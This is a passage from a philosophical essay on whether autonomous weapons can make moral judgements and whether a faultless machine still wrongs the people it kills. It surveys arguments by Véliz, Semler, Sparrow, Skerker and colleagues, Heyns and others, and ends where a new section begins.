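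A defender of the argument could answer that a trained network is a code too, since a computer applies its numbers step by step. But this answer changes the meaning of "codifiable". For McDowell, a code is a set of principles that a person could read and apply. The pickup supports his claim that no such code is ever complete, but a computer doesn't need one. It needs only a procedure for reaching verdicts about situations, which may consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as principles. The pickup is no evidence against the existence of such a procedure. So the first premise is false if "codifiable" has McDowell's meaning, and the second lacks support if the word has the wider meaning.

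Purves and colleagues grant that they may be mistaken, but they say that if they are right, their objection will apply to every future machine. It would, but that doesn't make the objection more likely to be correct. An argument about what machines can never do seems a weak foundation for weapons policy when it rests on a contested theory of judgement.

Schieman has a more practical worry about machines trained on a large record of lawful attacks without any representation of the law itself. At best, such a machine will learn only an approximation of the rule that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal, perhaps that one doesn't target civilians other things being equal. Nobody will be able to inspect the machine to check which rule it has learned, and the difference might not show up in a thousand tests but then show up in a situation where other things are not equal. Schieman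 adds that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law required of them, an understanding that machines had not achieved.

Part of this argument is out of date. When Schieman wrote, trained systems struggled badly with tasks unlike their training examples, but language models can now take a rule stated in words and generate arguments about how it applies to an unfamiliar case. It is still difficult to check what a system has learned, which is a serious problem in a weapon. That makes it hard to know whether the machine's verdicts are right, but it is no reason to think they could never be right.

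Purves and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon can get the facts wrong, as when it takes a shovel for a rifle. It can carry out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. Or it can make a moral mistake by giving the wrong weight to facts it has right. Machines might well make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds, and people who would be shot by mistake have little reason to care which kind it was. Suppose that in 100 decisions a soldier makes 18 mistakes of fact or execution and 2 moral mistakes, while a machine makes 1 mistake of fact or execution and 4 moral mistakes. The machine makes twice as many moral mistakes but wrongly shoots 5 people instead of 20.

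### Keeping the machine within limits

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues that a targeting decision isn't morally flawed merely because a machine made it. In her reply to the argument about rules, which Arandjelović quotes at length, she accepts that machines may be poor at moral deliberation but denies that this matters much. An officer with a conscience, she argues, can restrict the weapon to situations where it can recognize *sufficient* conditions for permissible killing. The weapon doesn't have to replace soldiers everywhere or reason about whole missions.

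The argument requires only a sufficient condition for permissible killing. A complete account would have to cover every case, and McDowell may be right that nobody could write one, but a sufficient condition covers only some cases. Suppose an officer sends out a weapon that may attack enemy warships inside a certain stretch of open sea before noon. This condition leaves out almost everything there is to know about permissible killing, but it doesn't need the rest, because the weapon holds its fire whenever the condition isn't met. The officer has exercised the moral judgement beforehand by choosing the place, the hours and the kind of target.

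Other writers reach similar positions through the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle restricts when, where and under what limits armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. MacIntosh rejects the demand for human judgement at every point in a weapon's operation, and argues that "fire-and-forget" weapons are appropriate in many conditions. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the campaigners of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), asks whether a state might meet its legal duty to distinguish by directing its machines only against combatants and military objectives.

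Surprises make Burri's reply difficult to apply. The warship may surrender, or stop to pull survivors out of the water. The officer's condition was sufficient only as long as nothing unusual happened, and nobody can list in advance everything that would count as unusual, so McDowell's problem comes back on a smaller scale. Burri can tolerate some of this, since she claims only that a weapon used in this way would *almost* exclusively inflict permissible harm. How serious the problem is depends on the place. Few surprises are likely during a few hours on an empty sea, but in the village with ten fighters and 200 civilians, an officer would struggle to name any condition that stayed sufficient for that long.

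Arandjelović accepts Burri's reply but finds it needlessly cautious, because he thinks the argument about rules fails outright. Yet caution seems to be the reply's main advantage. It requires no theory of whether machines can judge, and a commander can use it to decide where not to send them.

### What else a moral agent might need

Even if engineers solved all these problems and a machine gave the same verdicts as a wise officer, including about the pickup, many philosophers would still deny that it had made a moral judgement.

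Moor's scale of four kinds of ethical machine helps show what proponents of this view deny. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose behaviour does good or harm, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safeguards built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out what matters ethically in many kinds of situation and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, not merely in accordance with it. A *full ethical agent*, such as a normal adult, can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things. Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well the scale serves regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

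A landmine is an impact agent, and a missile that can't lock on to any building on a list of hospitals is an implicit one. Moor thinks a machine could become an explicit agent without becoming a full one, and he recommends that machine ethics aim for this. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the distinction between explicit and full agents. Véliz argues that nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately unless it could feel, so explicit and full agents are the same thing. If Véliz is right, a machine without feelings can be at most an implicit agent, like a cash machine.

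Philosophers disagree about what machines lack that moral agents need. Kenneth Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that it is consciousness. Himma counts dogs as agents because they do things, whereas a tree growing leaves is not acting. But dogs are not moral agents, because only people can deliberate on reasons. Moral agents also have to answer for their behaviour, and Himma thinks praising or punishing something makes sense only if it can have conscious states such as pride and shame.

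This is a good reason not to put a robot on trial, but a weaker reason to deny that it can judge. A man who can't feel shame because of a brain injury might still know that shooting prisoners is wrong and be able to explain why.

Véliz's argument bears more directly on judging. Véliz argues that moral agency requires *sentience*, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. The argument adapts the zombie from the philosophy of mind, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no experiences. A *moral zombie* gives to charity, keeps promises and sometimes betrays its friends, but feels nothing about any of it. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it did so for the reason the woman gave, since it has no idea what hurting is.

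On this account, feelings provide what Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". Someone about to hurt another person imagines the result, flinches, and stops. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with numerical weights. Véliz concludes that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, examines a related "Organic view", which holds that humanoid robots built with present computing technology lack properties of living organisms that full moral agency requires.

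Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can discuss moral arguments fluently, but feel no remorse or sympathy and, in Véliz's view, cannot appreciate morality. But psychopaths may understand that what they do is wrong and not care, which would make them bad moral agents rather than failed ones. They also have trouble controlling their behaviour in general, which could explain their failure as moral agents without reference to missing emotions.

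A narrower proposal is that having moral concepts requires particular moral emotions. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares "morally wrong" with "red". A blind woman with a device that measures the wavelength of light from whatever she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. She would miss some connections, such as the one between a colour and a calm mood, because those depend on how the colour looks. In the same way, somebody who had never felt guilt or indignation would miss part of what "wrong" means. The comparison seems to prove less than Rodogno wants, because the blind woman does have the concept of red, even if hers is poorer, and she can learn from other people which colours calm them.

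### The power to set one's own ends

Some critics emphasise freedom more than feeling. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. Every autonomous weapon acts autonomously, but it would have autonomy only if it could reflect on its given aims and reject them. Bellaby argues that present machines remain bound by purposes that people set for them, however many layers of learned behaviour lie between the programmer and the shot. Véliz likewise says that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions.

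Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that moral judgement requires being able to ask whether it is right to act on any given inclination or principle, as people always can. Sparks thinks someone who treats every moral question as a question about what maximizes happiness, and cannot wonder whether maximizing happiness is right, makes no moral judgements, even if the theory happens to be true. A robot that could only ask what the law of the land permits, which is roughly what Welsh recommends, would be in the same position. So would a system trained to predict the moral verdicts of ordinary people. It might predict them all correctly and still be unable to ask whether ordinary people were wrong, as they have been about slavery.

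Sparks does not rule out a machine having this capacity, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build it in. Bellaby argues that a machine with real autonomy might disagree with its makers, and would therefore be too unpredictable to arm. Together these claims present defenders with a dilemma, because a weapon must be able to question its purpose to be a moral agent, but that ability would make it unreliable as a weapon.

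But armies have always relied on people who can question their orders. They manage the risk through training, law and the expectation that most soldiers will refuse only monstrous commands. Soldiers also get their first values from parents and teachers, and reflect on them later, if at all. The difference between a soldier and a machine here seems to be the ability to revise those values, whatever their source, and that ability may come in degrees.

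### Agency without experience

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define moral agency without reference to the mind, so they need not identify what machines lack. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. At a given level, it is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can adapt the way it changes state. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call this "mind-less morality", and they distinguish being *accountable* for something, which requires only being its source, from being *responsible* for it, which also requires the right intentions.

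By this standard an adaptive missile could be a moral agent. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent cannot be separated from evaluating it as responsible, because to be a moral agent is to be responsible for one's moral actions. Floridi and Sanders may use the term differently, but calling the missile a moral agent in their sense does not answer Heyns's denial that robots have moral agency.

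Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, keeps the demanding sense of moral agency but argues that it does not require experience. Semler examines four capacities that moral agency seems to need and asks whether something without feelings could have each one.

To *act*, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, most of which have no particular feel. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. To have *moral concepts*, an agent must use them accurately and flexibly. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it, how it changes their behaviour, and that causing it is usually wrong. To *respond to moral reasons*, an agent must notice what matters, treat it as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision accordingly, so that it would behave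 differently if the facts were different.

*Moral understanding* is the hardest of the four. Semler borrows tests for it from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same for a similar case with different reasons. None of these abilities obviously requires feelings. In the pickup case, someone who had them could explain why the farmer should be spared and say what would change if he were carrying mortar shells under the blankets.

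A natural objection is that real understanding requires some acquaintance with suffering, even if not with every kind. Semler replies that people constantly understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and a person with depression may rightly resent a friend who claims to understand because she has been sad. So it isn't clear how a small amount of personal pain could provide the understanding that the objection says depends on it.

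All of Semler's examples involve people who have felt *something*, though, so the conclusion is partly speculative, as Semler admits. The argument still shifts the burden of proof onto those who say that feeling is essential to judging, but it is less convincing about caring. Semler says that a being without experiences could desire that other people be well off. If "desire" means only a state that steers behaviour, a sufficiently complex thermostat might qualify, and Véliz will say that this is just the list with numbers again. Whether caring requires anything more depends on what one thinks caring is, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

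Semler's account does not imply that any present-day weapon is a moral agent. Semler says that simple chatbots do not qualify and that there is a long way to go. The argument does support Moor's claim that something can be an explicit agent without being a full one.

### Verdicts, understanding and responsibility

"Machines can't judge" can mean that they don't reach correct verdicts, that they don't understand why those verdicts are correct, or that they aren't responsible for them. In ordinary life, one of these abilities or responsibilities can be present without another. A dog trained to find explosives gives correct verdicts about suitcases without understanding why explosives matter. A bright ten-year-old can explain why soldiers must not shoot prisoners, but nobody would hold her responsible in the way an officer is. And an officer who knows the law and thinks hard may still reach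 the wrong verdict and be fully responsible for it.

The case for the good robot depends on the machine sorting people at least as reliably as soldiers do. Neither Himma's argument nor Véliz's directly refutes the claim that it can, because a being without shame or pain might still sort people correctly. Those who think that a machine would wrong the people it kills even if it sorted them correctly can turn to Purves and colleagues' second objection, which is about acting for the right reasons.

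Defenders of autonomous weapons need to show that a human being can fairly answer for the killing. Otherwise there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm done by a machine for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The machine itself does not have to be responsible, and the Quillette essayist never supposed that it would be. Véliz warns that calling machines moral agents would let their designers escape responsibility. That is a good reason to use the term carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether machines are moral agents.

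Even if a machine were a moral agent, that wouldn't settle whether it should make the decision. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, rejects the idea that we should be indifferent to whether a conscious or a non-conscious moral agent decides. Even a competent artificial agent would lack emotions and, unlike a human, moral status, and Semler thinks this rules it out for some decisions that involve relationships or certain forms of responsibility. Moor had similarly noted that a robot might be competent to choose a woman's dinner, yet she could still reasonably want to choose it herself.

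Understanding is the difficult one, because defenders may need it even if they would rather not. On the empty sea, a machine can give correct verdicts about warships without understanding why anyone may sink them, because the officer has already worked that out. An implicit agent in Moor's sense would be enough. In the village, one of the ten fighters may drop his rifle to carry a child out of a burning house, and another may turn out to be a prisoner with an empty gun whom the militia has pushed to the front. No officer will have foreseen both. To spare both men reliably, a machine would have to work out what mattered in scenes that nobody had described to it, which is close to what Hills's tests measure. It would have to be something like an explicit agent to do that.

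## The view that even a faultless machine wrongs the people it kills

Suppose a machine kills only people who are lawful targets and liable to be killed, recognizes every surrender, and harms no civilians. It shoots an enemy sentry at the moment a soldier would otherwise have shot him, and he dies just as quickly as he would have from the soldier's shot. If the machine's shot is still morally worse than the soldier's would have been, the difference must lie in something other than the death.

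Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least four accounts of the difference. Some would show only that killing by machine is morally defective, while others would show that the sentry himself has a complaint. A complaint is harder to establish, but critics need one to answer the defenders' question about whom the machine has wronged.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn moral judgement into rules. They also make an objection that would hold even if all the machine's decisions were correct.

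1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So when a machine decides to kill, the killing fails to meet a moral requirement, and this counts against using the machine.

Purves and colleagues draw their first premise from the just war tradition, which has long held that a ruler with a just cause may not go to war merely for plunder. They extend this concern with motives to the individual soldier and support the extension with two imaginary cases. For their second premise, they rely on the view that acting for a reason requires mental states that a machine lacks.

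A racist hates the people of a certain ethnic group and longs to murder them, but he knows he would not get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighbouring state, populated mainly by that group, invades his country. He enlists and kills scores of the invaders out of hatred, always within the rules of distinction and proportionality. Most people would feel that something is badly wrong here, even though a decent soldier might have killed the same men.

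The other soldier is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and he too defends his country within the rules. He is effective because killing doesn't trouble him. Purves and colleagues think that anyone who would object to sending this man should also object to sending a machine, since neither can act for moral reasons.

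They note that their objection fits Julia Markovits's account of morally worthy action, on which an action has moral worth if the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. Giving a friend flowers, for example, is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous. On this account, nothing a machine does can have moral worth.

That is probably true of present machines, but it isn't enough to show that the machine's shot is wrong. People do many permissible things that have no moral worth. A lifeguard who rescues a swimmer only to impress the people on the beach deserves little praise, but the swimmer has no complaint, and nobody would want the lifeguard to stay in his chair. Purves and colleagues also need the claim that killing without moral reasons is wrong even when the same killing would be permissible for somebody who had them.

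The example of the racist soldier doesn't establish this, because his hatred is an extra insult to the people he kills, and a machine doesn't hate anyone. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, later conceded that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Suppose that of 100 soldiers, 50 kill for the right reasons, 30 out of habit and 20 out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines would remove 50 good motives and 20 hateful ones. Whether that is a loss depends on how much worse hatred is than indifference, and on the real numbers, which nobody has. Skerker and colleagues accept that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to prefer machines.

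The sociopath is a better test because he has no evil motives, but our unease about him may have other sources. We are supposed to assume that he follows the rules, but it is hard to keep assuming this about a man who loves orders and feels nothing for others. He would presumably shoot prisoners if a lieutenant told him to. Also, a human being ought to care about other people, so his indifference is a fault in him, though it wouldn't be one in a machine or a rifle.

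Purves and colleagues anticipate the reply that armies already contain some sociopaths. They answer that knowing a few will get through recruitment is very different from a policy of sending them to war in large numbers. They also consider whether it might be kinder to use soldiers or machines that hard moral choices can't hurt. They think this only shows that a society must take more care to recruit people who can cope with such choices. Riesen, who defends autonomous weapons, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same psychological facts.

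Their objection is a pro tanto reason, which always counts against using the machine but could be outweighed if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They apply this to an improved landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They think it faces a serious objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They still regard it as a moral improvement, because ordinary mines kill civilians.

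This concession is sensible, but it makes the objection look odd. An ordinary mine kills soldiers and farmers alike, while the improved mine kills soldiers but spares farmers. It is hard to see what complaint a soldier killed by the improved mine would have that he wouldn't have if an ordinary one had killed him. If there is a moral defect here, it doesn't seem to be a wrong done to him.

### Respect between killer and killed

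Critics who think the sentry does have a complaint often start from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel argued that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject". Shooting at a soldier because he is fighting treats him as someone whose conduct matters, whereas bombing his family to break his spirit uses them to put pressure on him. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) develops this into an argument about autonomous weapons.

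1. A killing in war is permissible only if it expresses a relation between persons, in which the killer acknowledges the target's humanity and whatever makes him a legitimate target.
2. A machine is not a person and cannot stand in this relation to anyone.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the machine does the killing.
4. So nobody stands in the required relation to the victim, and the killing disrespects him.

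This would explain why accuracy doesn't remove the wrong. The machine classifies the sentry correctly, but the fact that he is a human being means nothing to it. Sparrow thinks that, in a fundamental sense, nobody has decided whether the sentry should live or die.

Sparrow doubts the third premise and admits that the strongest form of his argument depends on it. Unless machines are real moral agents, he says, we might equally well see the robot as a tool an officer uses to kill. The relation would then hold between the officer and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill, because who will step on it is not yet determined. But Sparrow thinks defenders are in an awkward position, because the more they praise a machine's ability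 to make complex decisions alone, the less it sounds like a tool.

A critic could accept the comparison with missiles and condemn both. As Sparrow notes, many people are already uneasy about mines and anonymous killing at long range. But artillery crews have been firing at map references for more than a century. If respect requires attention to the particular person one kills, much of the killing in modern war is disrespectful, and autonomous weapons are no different. If the gunner only needs to know that enemy soldiers are at that spot and to think it permissible to attack them, an officer who launches a machine can meet the same standard.

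Skerker and colleagues also question Sparrow's reading of Nagel. They think Nagel is mainly concerned with how an attack treats its target, and whether it is aimed at him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant. A machine that attacks only combatants passes that test. Purves and Jenkins had argued that a very accurate machine might even show more respect than soldiers do. Sparrow replied that sparing bystanders doesn't settle whether a weapon respects the people it is meant to kill, which seems right, since sparing my neighbour is not a way of respecting me. But the faultless machine also protects the sentry, because it will certainly stop if he surrenders or collapses from a wound, and a frightened soldier might not.

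Sparrow has a fallback argument that applies even if the robot is only a tool. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet it is a war crime, and Sparrow thinks it is wrong because it expresses disrespect. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and he thinks convention also partly determines whether sending a robot to kill is disrespectful. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea, which he interprets as a widely shared belief that exposing people to death by robot treats them "like vermin". On this view, the officer who sends the robot does stand in a relation of disrespect to the people she kills. Sparrow concedes that this argument is much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but he considers it strong enough to support a treaty banning them.

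Sparrow uses the fallback to answer one common defence of autonomous weapons. The same Hellfire missile could come from a helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous weapon, and defenders say its origin can't matter to the person it hits. Sparrow replies that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is using the whole robot to kill, not just the missile, and that the robot can be a disrespectful means of killing even if the missile is ordinary.

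This objection depends on conventions, and conventions change. If people come to regard autonomous weapons as ordinary equipment, using one will no longer express anything, and the objection will lapse even though nothing has changed for the sentry. Sparrow points out that people once accepted chemical weapons too, and he suggests that a successful ban on autonomous weapons would recognize truths that held before the ban. But poison gas chokes people whatever anyone thinks of it, and Skerker and colleagues observe that autonomous weapons aren't cruel to their targets in the way that gas and napalm are. The comparison with corpses is closer, because there too the wrong lies in what the act means. Even so, someone who mutilates a corpse usually wants to degrade the dead man, whereas an officer may send a machine to protect a village.

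### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow that these weapons disrespect their targets, but for a different reason. They begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer is the *moral equality of combatants*, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to fight within the rules and equally liable to attack, whichever side is in the right.

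Skerker and colleagues explain this by analogy with the police. In a just society, an officer who follows proper procedure can arrest a suspect without wronging him. They think this is because everybody has a duty to support just institutions, which people fulfil partly by giving up certain claims against the officials who do the institutions' work. Tourists give up similar claims against foreign police. In war, soldiers give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, in exchange for permission to attack them. Soldiers don't expressly agree to this, but Skerker and colleagues say we can model them as having agreed. They say we can't model soldiers as agreeing to let only the just side fight, because no authority exists that could settle which side is just.

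A soldier gives up his claim not to be killed by some people, but not by others. A civilian who kills him still wrongs him, as does an enemy soldier who kills him wantonly. The objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine can't be one of those to whom he gave up that claim.

1. A soldier can attack an enemy soldier without wronging him only because the enemy has given up his right not to be attacked.
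2. Soldiers give up this right only to beings that can bear duties, and bearing duties requires a grasp of the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot grasp the value of human life.
4. An officer cannot pass on her permission to kill to something that could not hold it.
5. So an officer who sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers wrongs them.

Skerker and colleagues support the fourth premise with examples from civilian life. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records hasn't given him permission to send them to another firm. An executive can't transfer his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

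Unlike the argument from right reasons, this argument gives the sentry a complaint of his own, because he never gave up his right not to be killed by the machine that shot him. It also avoids the problem of bad motives, because a soldier who kills out of hatred still has the capacity to act for moral reasons, which is what matters on this view. And it distinguishes autonomous weapons from missiles. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he makes the targeting decision himself and can wrestle with what he has done.

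A referee raised a serious dilemma for Skerker and colleagues. If a machine is too simple to follow the laws of war, it is only a means by which the officer kills, so she hasn't passed her permission on to anything. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must have the makings of a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their right to it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines, but reply that a sophisticated one could follow the rules better than soldiers do merely by making fewer factual and practical mistakes, without any of the capacities that moral agency requires.

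That reply shows only that a sophisticated machine need not be a moral agent. For the argument to work, the machine must also be more than a tool, with enough agency that the officer no longer counts as the one doing the targeting, but too little to hold a permission. Skerker and colleagues say that autonomous weapons have this intermediate status, but they don't argue that the machines are more than tools. Their concession about simple machines is also large, because it exempts any autonomous weapon that merely fires at whatever matches a fixed description.

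Conscripts are another problem for this view, which treats soldiers as accepting the terms by volunteering and openly leaves aside the more complex argument that would cover conscripts. Suppose the sentry is a conscript who would have gone to prison if he had refused to serve. If he never gave up his right not to be attacked, then the soldier in the ditch would have wronged him too, and the machine is no worse in this respect. If he did give it up, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, then volunteering was never essential. The terms then depend entirely on what soldiers could reasonably accept, and it isn't obvious that those terms would exclude machines. A soldier who might one day have to surrender could reasonably prefer an enemy that never shoots people with their hands up.

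The argument is also of little use to people who reject the moral equality of combatants. On their view, soldiers who fight in an unjust war thereby lose their right not to be attacked, as the gunman does when he fires on refugees. The gunman has no agreement with the sniper, so replacing the sniper with a machine can't break one. Soldiers on the just side have done nothing to lose their rights, so an unjust enemy that attacks them wrongs them whether it uses machines or people.

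Skerker and colleagues don't expect to persuade such people. They mainly want to explain why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and they think anyone who believes in the equality of combatants will feel this aversion whether or not the doctrine is true. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no more horrible than death by terrorist. Even for believers, the contract covers only fighters who respect the laws of war and fight for political communities that are basically just. The salafi-jihadis in the Quillette essay would almost certainly fall outside it, so it can't explain what would be wrong with letting a robot kill them.

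### Dignity and the hope of mercy

Heyns's argument covers everyone, including jihadis, because it depends on human dignity instead of an agreement. It can be put as follows.

1. Every person has a right to dignity, and keeps it even after becoming a lawful target.
2. Killing someone is compatible with his dignity only if a human being has considered whether it is really necessary in this case.
3. People who program or launch a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance, about hypothetical cases.
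4. So a fully autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the people it kills.

Heyns compares such a weapon to a mandatory death penalty. Human rights lawyers widely object to laws that require judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, because nobody then considers whether the particular prisoner should die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down. He thinks the law was wrong partly because legislators had decided in the abstract that a certain category of people could be killed.

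The death penalty is the better of the two comparisons, because the airline passengers were innocent, while the sentry is assumed to be liable to be killed. But a judge has the prisoner in court and can deliberate for weeks, and soldiers in battle rarely give an enemy that kind of consideration. Heyns allows for this by requiring human deliberation only at some point in the process that leads to an attack, not necessarily before each shot.

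This makes his position more moderate than the slogan about "morality and mortality" suggests. He imagines a commander hiding in a building with civilians. Instead of flattening the building, an army could send in a weapon that finds and attacks only him. Heyns thinks this might be acceptable, because a human picked the target, the space is confined, and the weapon strikes soon after release. Similarly, an officer who had studied the sentry's post and sent the machine there ten minutes before dawn could say she had considered whether the attack was necessary. The dignity argument is much stronger against a weapon that roams a province for a month attacking whoever fits its criteria.

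Some defenders deny that dignity is relevant. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, calls the dignity objection "almost bizarre", since no tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death in war. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes him and grants that these systems don't kill in a fundamentally different way, but replies that he misses the point. Heyns would presumably agree, since he accepts that the rocket is the same in both cases and objects to how the decision to launch it is made.

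Heyns also thinks people targeted by autonomous weapons lose something before any shot is fired. Someone facing a human enemy can hope for pity, even if the chance is tiny. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns says that until now force in war has had to be legal and a human being has also had to think it warranted, and that autonomous weapons remove the second requirement.

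The faultless machine would give the sentry everything he has a right to, including his life if he surrendered. It could never show him mercy, but he has no right to mercy, so it is puzzling how the lack of it could wrong him. The law on pardons suggests an answer. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, anyone sentenced to death has a right to *seek* a pardon, though not to receive one. Perhaps soldiers likewise have a right to an enemy who is able to show them mercy. Unlike the prisoner, though, a soldier under artillery fire has nobody to petition, and few people think the gunners violate his rights for that reason.

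### The freedom to spare

Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky try to make the point without relying on compassion. They argue that because the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, a machine that attacks whenever the law allows takes away a freedom that matters to both sides.

The argument begins with stories that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected about soldiers who declined to shoot. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, sees an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell doesn't fire, though shooting would have broken no rule. He admits that he was a poor shot, but he also says that a man holding up his trousers is a fellow creature, not a "Fascist".

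Shany and Shereshevsky care most that Orwell was free to shoot or to hold his fire. They would value that freedom whatever his motive, even if he had held his fire on a whim. As long as humans make the decision, neither side has to regard the outcome as fixed. They connect this with dignity through the idea that people should have a part in shaping their own lives, and with the law through the idea that permission to kill is a reluctant compromise. An army of machines might apply all the force the law permits, against every lawful target, all the time.

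Suppose soldiers attack a battalion of 600 conscripts, kill 150, and let the rest run for home. Machines in the same attack could kill all 600 before anybody surrendered, and they would have complied with the law on targeting as long as the fleeing men remained lawful targets. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, note that people have long associated systematic killing with some of the darkest episodes in history, though defenders of autonomous weapons now present dispassionate killing as a moral advance. The 450 extra deaths are a good reason to side with the critics here.

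But the machines in this example are faultless only in the sense that they obey the law. Once the conscripts are running home, there may be no need to kill them, and a machine that also met the ethical requirement of necessity would let them go. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that engineers might build machines that hold fire even when the law permits shooting, and that this would weaken their argument. They doubt such machines will be built soon, since few states seem to have concrete plans for them. They also point out that this restraint would also be programmed, so it is unclear how far it would restore the freedom they care about.

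That freedom seems to matter because a person might see something in the man with the trousers and respond to it. An open outcome can't be what matters. Suppose an officer sets a machine to spare one lawful target in twenty, chosen at random. Every target then has some hope of surviving, but hardly anyone would think this had restored the targets' dignity. If the person's response is what matters, the argument again relies on compassion and faces the same difficulty as before, that soldiers also respond to what they see with fear and rage.

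Commanders who use machines still have some freedom to spare people. They can decide not to launch the machines, or forbid them to attack barracks at night. Machines do remove the chance for somebody to change their mind at the sight of a particular person, but long-range weapons have already removed much of that chance. Mercy can also endanger other people. Orwell thought the running man was probably carrying a message to an officer, and for all Orwell knew, the message could have got his own comrades killed.

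### The price in lives

Heller objects that views of this kind would accept more deaths. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he says that anyone who cites compassion as an argument against more discriminating weapons must also count the cases in which soldiers show none and intentionally kill civilians. The objection is more serious if the machine is faultless. In the village, the patrol would kill four civilians and lose two soldiers, whereas the machine would kill only the ten fighters.

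Most of the critics would accept the machines in such a case, or at least might. Purves and colleagues would if the machine saved enough lives. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good consequences of using the machines. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument could be overridden if machines dramatically outperformed soldiers, though they think it raises the standard machines would have to meet. These objections therefore matter most when machines and soldiers would do about equally well, which is also when an army has the weakest humanitarian reason to prefer machines.

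Heyns still supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though he accepts that it could lead to deaths, perhaps very many. He compares it to the ban on torture, which human rights lawyers defend even where torture might save people. But a torturer inflicts something terrible on a person who would otherwise have escaped it, whereas the ten fighters die whichever way the commander attacks. It is hard to believe that how they are selected for death matters as much as torture does, or more than the lives of four villagers.

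Heyns also thinks that people lose part of their own moral agency when machines kill in their name, and that over the centuries humanity will have less incentive to prevent wars if machines do the killing. He may be right, and these could be strong reasons for a treaty. But they concern everyone who would live in such a world, so they don't show that the machine wrongs the fighters in particular.

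The villagers would presumably prefer the machine. Sparrow warns against treating such a preference as consent, because the attacking army is in effect telling civilians to accept the risk from its machines or face its soldiers. He is right that a preference expressed under that threat can't justify attacking the village. But if the attack is going ahead anyway, the villagers' preference is a good reason to send the machine.

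## The view that humans do the killing and the machine is a tool

Many defenders of autonomous weapons regard the machine as a tool, like a rifle, which nobody expects to have a conscience. In their view it decides nothing, so it doesn't matter whether it can act for the right reasons or respect an enemy's humanity. Those requirements apply to whoever decides to kill, and that is always a human being. If these defenders are right, most objections to a faultless machine fail, because nearly all of them assume that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon hands the decision over to it.

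### The decision at installation

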